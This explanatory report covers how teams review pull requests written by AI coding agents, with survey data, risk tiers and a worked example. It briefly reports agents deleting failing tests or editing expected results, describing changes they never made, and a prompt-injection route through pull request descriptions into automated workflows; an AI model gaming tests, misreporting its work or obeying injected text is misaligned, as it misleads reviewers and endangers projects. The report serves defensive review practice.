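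The software company Assembled had a similar experience. After its engineers adopted agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, while merged pull requests rose only slightly. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports promising early results after the company let an automated reviewer approve low-risk changes. Wang is the company's chief technology officer, and more merges wouldn't necessarily mean more useful software, but the company did test a change to its review process.

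Worse drafts are the most serious rival explanation. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, according to Slashdot. An AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), adds that the pull requests in that version were no larger than before, so length doesn't explain the increase. If drafts are worse, the delay would still occur in review, but better drafts might reduce it more than extra reviewers would. Chen and Stratton's model allows for both more code and worse code.

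Reviewers may also have become stricter. One of the 21 engineers that Chen and Stratton interviewed said that, after outages, their company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. According to Pipeline Mag, only one senior engineer could approve changes on that engineer's project, and looked at the work about once a week. The wait there depended on who could approve changes rather than on how fast people could read. If a firm tightens its rules when it adopts agents, the staggered comparison's estimate of the agents' effect also includes the effect of the rules. More requested changes could then reflect higher standards rather than worse code.

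Much of the extra code may also have been unnecessary. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to screen ideas before anyone wrote code because engineering time was expensive, and that this step has disappeared. If developers now build things nobody has asked for, pull requests will rise faster than resolved issues, and speeding up review will mostly mean merging more unneeded work. In *On to the Next Bottleneck*, a survey of product and engineering leaders by the investment firm Madrona, 57% said that bottlenecks had shifted to review queues, but 49% named unclear specifications or requirements. These are opinions rather than measurements, and a team can easily have both problems.

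Demirer and colleagues also found signs of weak demand outside companies. From mid-2025 on, more new apps appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on the software site SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people need more time to discover them. Faster code review would not solve either problem.

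Integration and release work can also hold back finished code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports data from CircleCI, which sells tools for automated checks. Between the first quarter of 2026 and August, the number of automated workflows active on unmerged branches on a typical day rose by 40%, but most teams did not see a matching gain in delivery. Some of those branches may be waiting for reviewers, while others may belong to developers who have started too many things at once. Chen and Stratton's data help a little to separate review delays from release delays, because slow deployment would delay resolved issues but wouldn't by itself make reviews longer. Demirer and colleagues' count of releases can't separate them.

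Both studies may also miss some of the extra output. A team that publishes one release a month can put twice as many features into each without changing the number of releases. Issues could also have become larger, so in the August version Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each would take to resolve, and found no change in the average predicted time. Their check can't cover useful work that nobody entered in Jira. Quartz (2026) notes that code written now may ship weeks or months later, so some of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found may only be a delay.

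Review therefore probably limits output at many firms, though how much of the gap it explains is unknown. Public projects provide much weaker evidence of this, because many have no separate reviewer and the code in the data had already reached the main branch.

### What faster review could be worth

Chen and Stratton also use their model to project output up to 2031. In the November version, if review stays at its current speed, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its starting level. In the first projection, output levels off because people can't check enough of the extra code to make use of it, much as in the example with eight units of code.

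The difference between these projections estimates the gain in output from faster review if review is the main limit. If unclear demand or release work became the next bottleneck, output would stop growing well before reaching 4.4 times. The projection also depends on reviewers becoming faster without missing more faults.

Woodruff worries that the larger figure will encourage firms to weaken review. A firm could shorten the time to approval by making changes smaller and improving its tests, which would help people understand each change sooner. It could also do so by setting a target for merge times or letting software approve more changes. A manager who watches only the time to approval therefore could not tell whether anyone still understood the code.

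## Preparing an agent's change before asking a person to review it

Submitters can make review faster but no less thorough by reading, trimming and explaining an agent's change before anyone else sees it, so the reviewer doesn't have to do that work. When Newman and colleagues asked developers what helps most with the volume of AI-written code, review before submission came first.

### What reviewers receive

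The paper doesn't name the company it covers, though three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. The 24 interviews, mostly with people who had heavy review loads, lasted about 50 minutes each. The researchers used themes from the interviews to write a survey and emailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. Between July 29 and August 21, 2026, they collected 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%. People who were frustrated with review may have been more likely to answer. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so most comparisons with the time before AI use answers from about 240 to 320 people.

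| What reviewers encountered | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Too little time or attention to review as thoroughly as they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra work to understand a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| A description without the context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
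| Too little information about the author's intent | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| An author who couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Oversized changes were the most common of the 21 problems in the survey, and the one that had grown most. Although 56% of respondents said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem, respondents were about evenly split on whether missing information about intent had become more or less common. Review also left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before (24% disagreed), and 53% had less patience and focus for it.

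Interviewees complained that submitters repeated mistakes, ignored their comments when revising and didn't respect their time, but survey respondents said, on balance, that all three problems had become less common. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so they may see the worst cases. Interviewees also complained that descriptions left out the reason for a change and that some tests checked nothing useful, whereas the survey showed better descriptions and no clear change in testing. One interviewee suggested that more pull requests now have at least some description and tests.

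### What developers say would help

Respondents picked the two most helpful remedies from a list of 14 changes to how teams organise review. These are some of them:

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
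| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Authors say how they used AI and how well they understand the code | 18% | 10% |

Having authors run AI review before submission also ranked first on a separate list of ways to use it. A remedy's rank depends partly on how many people have tried it, so size limits and disclosure may be more popular among people who know them than their low ranks suggest.

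Newman and colleagues stress that they recorded how helpful people found each remedy, not its effect on review, so none of this shows that the remedies work. Reviewers may favour self-review simply because it moves work to the submitter, even if the submitter spends as much time on it as the reviewers save.

### Read the change and remove what nobody asked for

The submitter should start by reading what the agent wrote. Bakker (2026) argues in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that submitters needn't know every line, but must know which public interfaces have changed, how the program will behave differently and what the risks are. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 AI policies from open-source projects and found that 67% require close human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it. If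 the submitter skips this step, the reviewer's questions go to someone who can't answer them. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described coaching an author's agent through review comments, but the agent still failed.

The next step is to remove anything the task didn't need. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured unneeded code in 7,660 successful changes by GitHub's Copilot agent, running 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, 11% of the blocks in the average change were counted as unneeded.

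Of the unneeded blocks, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on similar inputs. A reviewer then has to work out whether anyone wanted the new behaviour. Developers' own solutions to the same tasks had no less unneeded code by this measure, at about 14%, although the agents did slightly worse on a stricter check. Trimming is therefore worthwhile for both agents' and developers' code.

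Submitters can't leave all of the trimming to software. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each part of their changes and drop whatever they couldn't justify, the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. Automatically deleting any code whose removal didn't make the available tests fail found 67%, but fewer than half of those deletions were correct, and 11% of the changes no longer solved the task.

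### Split it if it is too large

A reviewer who receives several unrelated changes at once has to keep all of them in mind, and can't approve the good parts without the rest. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 51% of reviewers said they put off or skip very large AI-written pull requests that the submitter hasn't clearly divided up. This is easiest to prevent before the agent starts. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends giving agents narrow tasks because larger changes merge less often.

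Some teams go further and block pull requests above a certain size. One objection is that a strict limit on total lines would mostly discourage agents from adding tests. In the Python tasks that Goel and colleagues studied, the median model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developer had, but only 1.09 times as many when test files were excluded.

Splitting can also make a change harder to follow. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees worked on a team that had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging one would do. Splitting also doesn't reduce the total amount of code, so smaller pieces help only if each makes sense by itself.

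A limit based on purpose avoids some of these problems. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if the current one touches more than five unrelated files, or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. Teams that want a numeric limit could exclude test files from the count and let submitters exceed the limit if they explain why the change can't be split.

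### Run the automated checks and an AI reviewer

Two thirds of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey want automated checks to pass before they start on an AI-written pull request. Otherwise they may read code that the submitter is about to replace, or spend their time on small problems. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found that formatting problems and missing documentation contribute substantially to stalled review discussions, and recommends catching them automatically.

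An AI reviewer can find some of the remaining mistakes. Bakker argues for running it before opening the pull request, because running it afterwards adds delay and colleagues may already have started reading. An engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks everyone on the team to do this, then repeats the AI review to check whether they did.

The submitter should reread the change after acting on the AI reviewer's comments, because these can lead an agent to add things that nobody requested. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task that an agent solved by itself in 24 lines. When the agent worked with an AI reviewer, the reviewer asked about a user calling a certain function separately. The agent wrote extra code for that case and removed an existing setting, and the 32-line change failed the task's tests.

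### State the intent

The finished code doesn't show which alternatives the submitter rejected or what they were still unsure about. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) argues that reconstructing this takes more of a reviewer's effort than the code itself does. The most common reason Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave for putting off an AI-written pull request was a vague, generic description (65%).

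A longer pull request description doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. Bakker finds that agents' descriptions typically list every change but take a long time to read. Bakker recommends one sentence on what changed and why, followed by specific questions for the reviewer, such as whether anyone can think of a way a new default value could fail.

Submitters also need to check an agent's description against the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two in 23,247 agent-generated pull requests and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. Their automatic method missed almost half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true share may be higher. The most common problem was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. Only 28% of pull requests with a mismatch were accepted, compared with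 80% of the rest.

It is less clear how much a good description speeds up review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to well-structured pull request descriptions, though the changes they described may also have been simpler. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that better commit messages didn't consistently raise acceptance or shorten review.

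### Show evidence of testing

A reviewer can't tell from "all tests pass" whether any test covers the new behaviour, so they have to read the tests closely or try the program themselves. For a bug fix, GitHub recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code. Rahman and colleagues' respondents asked for evidence that fits the risk, such as measurements for a change meant to improve speed or a plan for undoing a risky one.

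In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure how often pull requests contain evidence that matches the change. They used the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a kind of test. Their tool compared 1,454 agent-generated pull requests with human ones from the same projects, matched by date and approximate size. The table shows how often the tool found both the work and the matching evidence, where that kind of evidence was relevant.

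| What the pull request changed | Matching evidence | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something a stated requirement called for | Evidence that it meets the requirement | 27% | 10% |
| Behaviour of the whole system | An end-to-end test | 33% | 15% |
| A connection between components | A test of them working together | 28% | 12% |
| Logic inside one component | A test of that component | 58% | 52% |

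These figures are the tool's classifications. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 4% to 60%, below the 80% minimum that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance. The two human labelers often disagreed with each other, so it is hard to say how wrong the tool was.

A language model judged the first three rows, and it may have favored the agents' pull requests because they were better documented. For instance, 30% of them linked to an issue, compared with 12% of the human ones. A fixed rule that ignored the description determined the last row, where the gap disappeared after adjustment for issue links, included tests and size. But that rule could count an existing test file with a similar name, even if the file didn't test the changed code.

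The study therefore can't show that agents verify their work better than people do. But it gives submitters a reason to name the relevant test and explain what it checks, because a change with a polished description may have had little testing. The tool's explanations were also unreliable. Of the 77 that reported no added test, 21 were about changes that contained a test file.

### Say how the agent was used

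Hora and colleagues found that 49% of open-source AI policies require contributors to disclose AI use, 5% explicitly make disclosure optional, and the rest don't address it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) sets out the main argument for disclosure, which is that it helps reviewers decide how closely to look. Disclosure may also affect what they look for. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees checks every condition in code that a person wrote, while another checks whether an AI-written change is the right one at all.

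A yes-or-no label for AI use stops being useful once nearly every pull request carries one, as happened at the company that set out to double its output. Some of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed also found it hard to say how much of a change AI had written, or didn't find disclosures useful.

Disclosing AI use may also make reviewers less willing to accept a change. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they would accept, without further explanation, a reorganisation of code that passed its checks. 52% said this was likely for a human-written change, but only 20% did for an AI-written one. The questions differed slightly and always came in the same order, which may exaggerate the gap, but the gap still gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, promise no penalty for using AI but reject pull requests they suspect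 of undisclosed use.

Some projects also object to naming the tool. The Linux kernel project stopped requiring contributors to name the model because it didn't want to give companies free advertising. The Python library Requests requires contributors to take full responsibility for every line and to remove tags that credit an AI as co-author.

A short statement of what the agent wrote and what a person has read and tested gives a reviewer more information than a label does, without advertising the tool. It doesn't remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. Few projects ask for this much detail. Only 13% of the disclosure items that Hora and colleagues counted concerned the extent of AI use, compared with 33% for the tool's name.

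### Rewriting a poor description

Suppose the developer at the online shop gives the tax-rounding fix to an agent. The agent corrects the rounding, but it also makes the tax function reject negative amounts and redesigns the receipt. It writes this description:

> Improve tax handling
>
> This PR makes the tax module more accurate and easier to maintain. It adds validation, updates receipt formatting and includes tests. All tests pass.

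A reviewer can't tell from this what was wrong or what the tests check. "Robust validation" also hides a serious fault. The change would break refunds, because the shop handles them as negative amounts.

The submitter notices this while reading the change and removes the new restriction. They move the receipt design to a separate pull request, run the checks and turn down an AI reviewer's suggestion to store tax rates in memory, which has nothing to do with rounding. They then write a new description:

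> **Round sales tax once per basket instead of once per item**
>
> Some customers pay a cent too much because we round the tax on each item before adding it up. This change adds the exact amounts first and rounds the total. It doesn't alter past orders. The new test buys three items at $1.06 with 10% tax. The old code fails the test because it charges $3.51, while the new code charges $3.50. I also refunded this order in the test shop and got $3.50 back. Could you check whether the invoices will cause trouble for the accounts team? They list tax as 11 cents per item, which adds up to 33 cents, but the total tax is now 32 cents. A coding agent wrote the code and the test. I read every changed line and wrote this description myself.

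The reviewer can confirm the main claim by running the new test on the old code. They can then spend most of their time on the invoices, where the submitter needs help.

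## Deciding how much attention each change gets

Even when changes are well prepared, a team may not have time to read them all closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-generated code. Half said they require extra human review for high-risk changes, so they already give some changes more attention than others. A team can do this deliberately by sending back changes that aren't ready, closing those it doesn't want, and then deciding how closely to read each of the rest.

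### Send back what isn't ready and close what isn't wanted

A change isn't ready for review if its automated checks fail, its description doesn't explain its purpose, or nobody can answer questions about it. Sending it back takes a minute or two, and the reviewer can read something else while the submitter fixes it. The reply should list everything the submitter needs to fix before resubmitting.

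*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey by Rahman and colleagues, asked reviewers how they decide how much attention to give a pull request. The respondents came from 31 countries, most had years of experience, and about half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Before starting on one, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Half put off changes that alter behaviour without adding tests, and 34% put off changes from people who haven't answered earlier comments. Only 19% said they apply the same conditions regardless of who or what wrote the code. Respondents chose these answers from lists and may act differently in practice.

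A change can be ready and still be unwanted, for example if it duplicates other work or adds a feature that doesn't fit the product. Someone who knows the team's plans should close it before anyone spends time on the code. Suspected AI use is a weaker reason to close a pull request. When Rahman and colleagues asked about one-off AI-assisted submissions from newcomers, 56% of respondents said they would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change, and only 13% said they would close what looked like unedited AI output.

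### Set the depth of reading

How closely to read a change depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do and how easily the team could undo it. A revert can restore an old page layout, but it can't recover deleted customer records or recall a sent email. The software company Atlassian keeps a catalogue of "Known Risks", types of change that reach many customers at once or that its automatic rollback can't promptly undo.

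A change also needs more time if the reviewer or submitter barely knows that part of the code, and less if a good test covers the new behaviour. But a change to payment code shouldn't drop to the lowest tier because it has strong tests, since the tests may have missed the same case as the code.

Adams and colleagues describe how Meta gives each diff a risk score. The code-hosting company GitLab has designed a system with four risk levels. *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* combines many signals but sets a minimum level for sensitive areas. Changes to login or database structure are always at least "high", and changes to payments or encryption are always "critical". GitLab designed the system because its current rules can require the same review for a safe reorganisation of 50 files as for a three-line change to login.

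A small team may need only three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A spelling correction on a help page, a new button colour | Confirms that the change does only what it claims |
| Medium | A new filter in a report that only staff use | Reads the main logic and the tests |
| High | A change to card payments, login or stored customer data | Reads every line and the code that depends on it, then tries the change |

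The examples describe effects rather than file types. A correction to the shop's refund terms is also a text change, but a mistake there could cost money.

Reviewers already distinguish between kinds of change in roughly this way. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

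| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganisation with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

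The kind of change mattered much more than who wrote it. Reorganisations are the hardest to classify, because a reviewer has to either trust the claim that the code's behaviour hasn't changed or check it. The web-hosting company Vercel counts reorganisations as low risk (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*).

### Dividing 20 hours among 60 changes

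Suppose a team has 20 reviewer hours for 60 changes and sorts them into the three tiers:

| Tier | Changes | Minutes each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 60 | 10 hours |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Low | 30 | 5 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| All | 60 | | 19 hours 10 minutes |

If the team gave all 60 pull requests equal time, each would get 20 minutes. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read about 67 lines of a change to payments in that time, while a spelling correction would get four times as long as it needs.

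Vercel's experience suggests that sorting changes by risk can get the risky ones reviewed sooner. After the company labelled changes by risk and then stopped requiring human review for the low-risk ones, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Vercel reports only the overall improvement, so it is unclear how much the labels alone contributed.

### What a wrong classification costs

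If the team puts a low-risk change in the high tier, it spends 55 minutes more than it needs to. The plan above has only 50 minutes to spare, so one such mistake uses them up.

The opposite mistake, reviewing a high-risk change as if it were low-risk, saves 55 minutes but lets more faults through. Suppose one in ten high-risk changes contains a serious fault, and reviewers find half of these faults in an hour but only a tenth of them in five minutes. The shorter review then adds 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4 percentage points, to the chance that a serious fault escapes. If such a fault takes 100 hours to repair, the team saves 55 minutes of review but adds an expected four hours of repairs. With these made-up rates, the shorter review would save time overall only if repairs took less than about 23 hours.

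Vercel therefore tuned its language-model classifier to raise false alarms rather than miss risky changes. It marks 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, which still leaves 7–8% of them in the low-risk group. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes separate lanes for low-risk and high-risk changes, also describes misclassifying risky changes as low risk as a potentially critical drawback.

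Too many false alarms would bring the team back to reading everything at the same depth. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested several ways of flagging risky changes at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of commits lead to incidents. Applied to 1,000 changes, of which 50 are risky, their results work out roughly as follows:

| Method | Risky changes flagged | Risky changes missed | False alarms |
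|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a standard statistical model | 39 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown six examples | 39 | 11 | 209 |

At 55 extra minutes each, 209 false alarms would take more than 190 hours. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and outperformed the older model the researchers tried, so current models may raise fewer false alarms. The XGBoost results may be better than they would be in practice, because the researchers tested it on a random mix of older and newer changes rather than only on changes made after the ones it was trained on.

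The size of a change was a poor guide to its risk. Kurup and colleagues scored their models from 0 to 1, combining the share of risky changes a model found with the share of its alarms that were correct. A model that used only measures of size, such as lines added, scored 0.57, while one that used only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.81.

A correct classification can also go out of date. GitLab's system assesses a pull request only once, and it shows how many commits the submitter has added since then but doesn't reassess the change. Reviewers should reconsider the tier whenever a revision touches new parts of the code, especially because an agent may rewrite much of a change in response to one comment.

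### Predicting the work a change will take

A team could plan its review time better if software estimated the work of reviewing each pull request when it arrived. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried this with AIDev, a public dataset of human and agent-generated pull requests. They used only information available at submission, including the length of the title and description, the lines and files changed, the project's popularity and the time of day. They trained several standard models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, doing this five times with a different fifth held back each time.

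The best model predicted whether a pull request would merge with 92.0% accuracy. Always guessing "merged" would have been 91.8% accurate, because that share of the pull requests merged. The published figures imply that the model identified fewer than five of the 82 rejections in every 1,000 pull requests. It was somewhat better at ranking. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, it rated the merged one as more likely to merge about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

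Effort was hard to predict too. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Their predictions of time to merge were off by an average of 24 hours. Much of the delay probably depends on who is available, which can't be seen in a pull request. The number of lines and files changed mattered more for predicting effort, and the length of the description and title for predicting acceptance.

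Agent-generated pull requests were slightly easier to classify as merged or rejected, probably because their formatting and descriptions are more regular. Pull requests written by people varied more in wording, structure and scope. Agents' pull requests also drew slightly more discussion and took longer to merge, but the prediction errors were similar for both groups. The paper ranks the signals only for the two groups combined, so it doesn't show whether a long description, for example, means something different when an agent wrote it.

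In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 33,707 agent-generated pull requests would be in the top fifth for reviews and comments. Their model ranked a pull request from the top fifth above one from the rest 96% of the time in tests on later pull requests, and 83% of the time on projects outside its training data. A team that picked the fifth with the highest predicted effort would have found 69% of the pull requests that were actually in the top fifth.

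However, 28% of these pull requests merged within a minute, which is rarely long enough to read one. The model may partly predict which changes people merge without review, rather than which ones need little review. Its estimates could help a team share out the work, but they shouldn't determine the risk tier, because a three-line change to login can be dangerous, while renaming a function in 50 files may take an hour to check and do little harm.

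### When a small change causes a large failure

Some harmless-looking changes cause serious failures, which is a problem for any system of tiers. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, switched off an internal testing tool that it didn't need at the time and that had no effect on customers. This triggered a bug in old code, and for about 25 minutes websites that made up 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. Nobody had noticed the bug for years because nobody had used that off switch on that kind of rule before (Cloudflare, 2025).

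Many reviewers would have put this change in the low tier, and an hour of reading it might not have helped, since the faulty line was elsewhere. The change was dangerous because it reached every server within seconds. Assigning tiers by how far a change spreads would have placed it higher, and a gradual release would probably have limited the damage more reliably than closer reading.

Configuration changes deserve particular attention. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, found that they were as risky as code changes but were often tested and released less carefully. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changes made after incidents were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to target server configuration. Engineers may have made some of these changes to prevent future failures,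 so the finding doesn't show that configuration caused the incidents.

A team can also check whether its low-risk tier is safe. In the example with 60 changes, reviewers could use the spare 50 minutes to pick three low-risk changes at random and spend 20 minutes on each instead of five. If they kept finding serious faults, the tier would be too broad.

### Whether agents' changes deserve different treatment

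Rahman and colleagues' respondents mostly hold the submitter responsible for an agent's code. One described reviewing "the submitter's work, not the model's output". In 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 61% made their acceptance of AI use depend on a person who understands the change and can explain it. Many also match their effort to what they see from the submitter, and 45% said that reviewing code with little visible human work feels more like an audit than a collaboration. When a submitter hasn't explained a change, tested it or taken responsibility for it, that work falls to reviewers, and the researchers call it "reviewability debt".

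Extra scrutiny is easy to defend when a change lacks evidence, because any submitter can supply it. Extra scrutiny based only on an AI label may be unfair to the submitter. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers identical code and found that they rated its author 9% less competent when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

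This bias may fade as AI use becomes normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, but a junior job title lowered both. Nearly all participants themselves used AI to write code. The researchers didn't check whether everyone noticed the note. The result also may not apply to pull requests from an agent's own account, because the note always named a human author.

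Rules can also single out junior developers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, March 2026) relayed a report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this. Inexperienced developers may well need more help, but such a rule would require senior sign-off for a junior developer's spelling correction and not for a senior engineer's change to payments.

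An agent's track record is a better reason to adjust the depth of review than AI authorship alone. In GitLab's design, AI authorship is one signal among many, and the company may later consider each AI tool or workflow's history of incidents and reverts. Meta already takes a similar approach with its RACER runbooks.

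## Reading an agent-written change and finding its faults

Once a change has a tier, someone has to read it. Review tools usually list the files alphabetically, but readers don't have to follow that order. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from it, often to start with the largest changes, the files most closely tied to the description, or the tests. For an agent's change, a useful order begins with what the submitter wanted and leaves the details of the code until the reviewer knows what to expect:

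| Step | What to read | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task and its purpose | A good solution to the wrong problem |
| 2 | Tests and configuration | Missing, weak or deleted tests, disabled checks |
| 3 | Interfaces and data | Changes that other code or stored records can't cope with |
| 4 | The main logic | Wrong conditions, behaviour nobody asked for |
| 5 | Code outside the change | Duplicates of existing functions, broken dependants |

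A low-risk change may need only the first two steps. GitHub fits a similar sequence into ten minutes, but a reviewer working at 200 lines an hour would cover only about 33 lines in that time.

### A change that passes its tests

Suppose the online shop gives an agent this task: "Show a return button on each item for 30 days after delivery." The agent adds two functions and a test, and all the automated checks pass.

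```python
def count_days(start, end):
    return (end - start).days

def can_return(item, today):
    if item.on_sale:
        return False
    return count_days(item.ordered_on, today) <= 30

def test_can_return():
    item = Item(ordered_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
                delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 1), on_sale=False)
    assert can_return(item, date(2026, 3, 20))
    assert not can_return(item, date(2026, 4, 15))
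```

The first function counts the days between two dates, and the second determines whether the button appears. The test confirms that a customer can return an item after 19 days but not after 45. The code is short and tidy, but it has three faults.

### Start with the task

The reviewer works out what a correct change must do before looking at the code, because someone who reads a plausible solution first can easily accept its interpretation of the task. Here, the change must count 30 days from delivery and treat every item the same way.

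Reviewers also bring knowledge that the agent didn't have. GitHub points out that an agent has no information about a team's past incidents or about operating limits that nobody wrote down in the codebase.

### Check what the tests are worth

The reviewer checks the tests next because the rest of the review will rely on them, starting with any change that makes the automated checks easier to pass, such as deleted or skipped tests, or a command rewritten to report success even when it fails. GitHub advises blocking any such change until the submitter justifies it. People have seen agents delete failing tests or edit the expected results, but Milanese et al. (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, couldn't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

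Configuration files can also create security holes. Some projects' automated workflows pass the text of a pull request to a language model and run the model's output as a command. An outsider could write a pull request description that causes the model to output harmful commands, which the workflow would run with the project's permissions.

The reviewer then checks whether any test runs the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) studied 4,882 agent-generated pull requests in Java and Python. Only about half of those that changed program code also changed tests. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing them was very weak evidence that the change worked.

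Even a test that runs the code may pass when the code is wrong. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming email. The test used only messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result is zero, so it still passed when the researchers replaced the function with a line that always returns zero. Heavy use of mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, is another warning sign because the test may check little beyond the mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

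Agents' tests are still often useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed. The agents' own tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests.

For a bug fix, the quickest check is to run the new test on the old code, where it should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tried this on merged performance fixes written by agents, and in 17 of 28 cases the tests passed on the old code. Those tests may have checked that the program still worked, but they didn't show that it had become faster. Of the 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower.

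That check doesn't help with the return button. The test would fail on the old code simply because `can_return` didn't exist yet. The reviewer can instead alter the new code and see whether the test fails. If they replace `ordered_on` with `delivered_on`, the test still passes because both dates in it are 1 March, so it can't show which date the 30 days run from. It also doesn't cover an item on sale.

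### Look at interfaces and data before the logic

An interface is the set of functions, inputs and results that other code relies on. Mistakes in interfaces or stored data can spread well beyond the change and may be hard to undo. If a change restructures a database, for example, the reviewer needs to know whether the old version of the program could still read the new database.

The return button stores no new data. Each item already has an order date and a delivery date, but the new functions never use the delivery date, which is a useful clue for the reviewer. The delivery date is blank until the parcel arrives, so the corrected code will have to handle items still on their way.

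### Follow one case through the main logic

GitHub recommends following the most important path through the code from input to output, rather than skimming everything. The reviewer should try extreme values, such as zero or an empty list, and check permissions on every branch.

Suppose a customer orders an item on 1 March, receives it on 11 March and opens the order page on 5 April. Only 25 days have passed since delivery, so the button should appear. But the code counts 35 days from the order date and hides the button. The reviewer can use this example to show the submitter the subtle error.

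Following the code also leads the reviewer to overlook the condition about sale items, which the task doesn't call for. The rule looks natural because some shops refuse to take back sale items.

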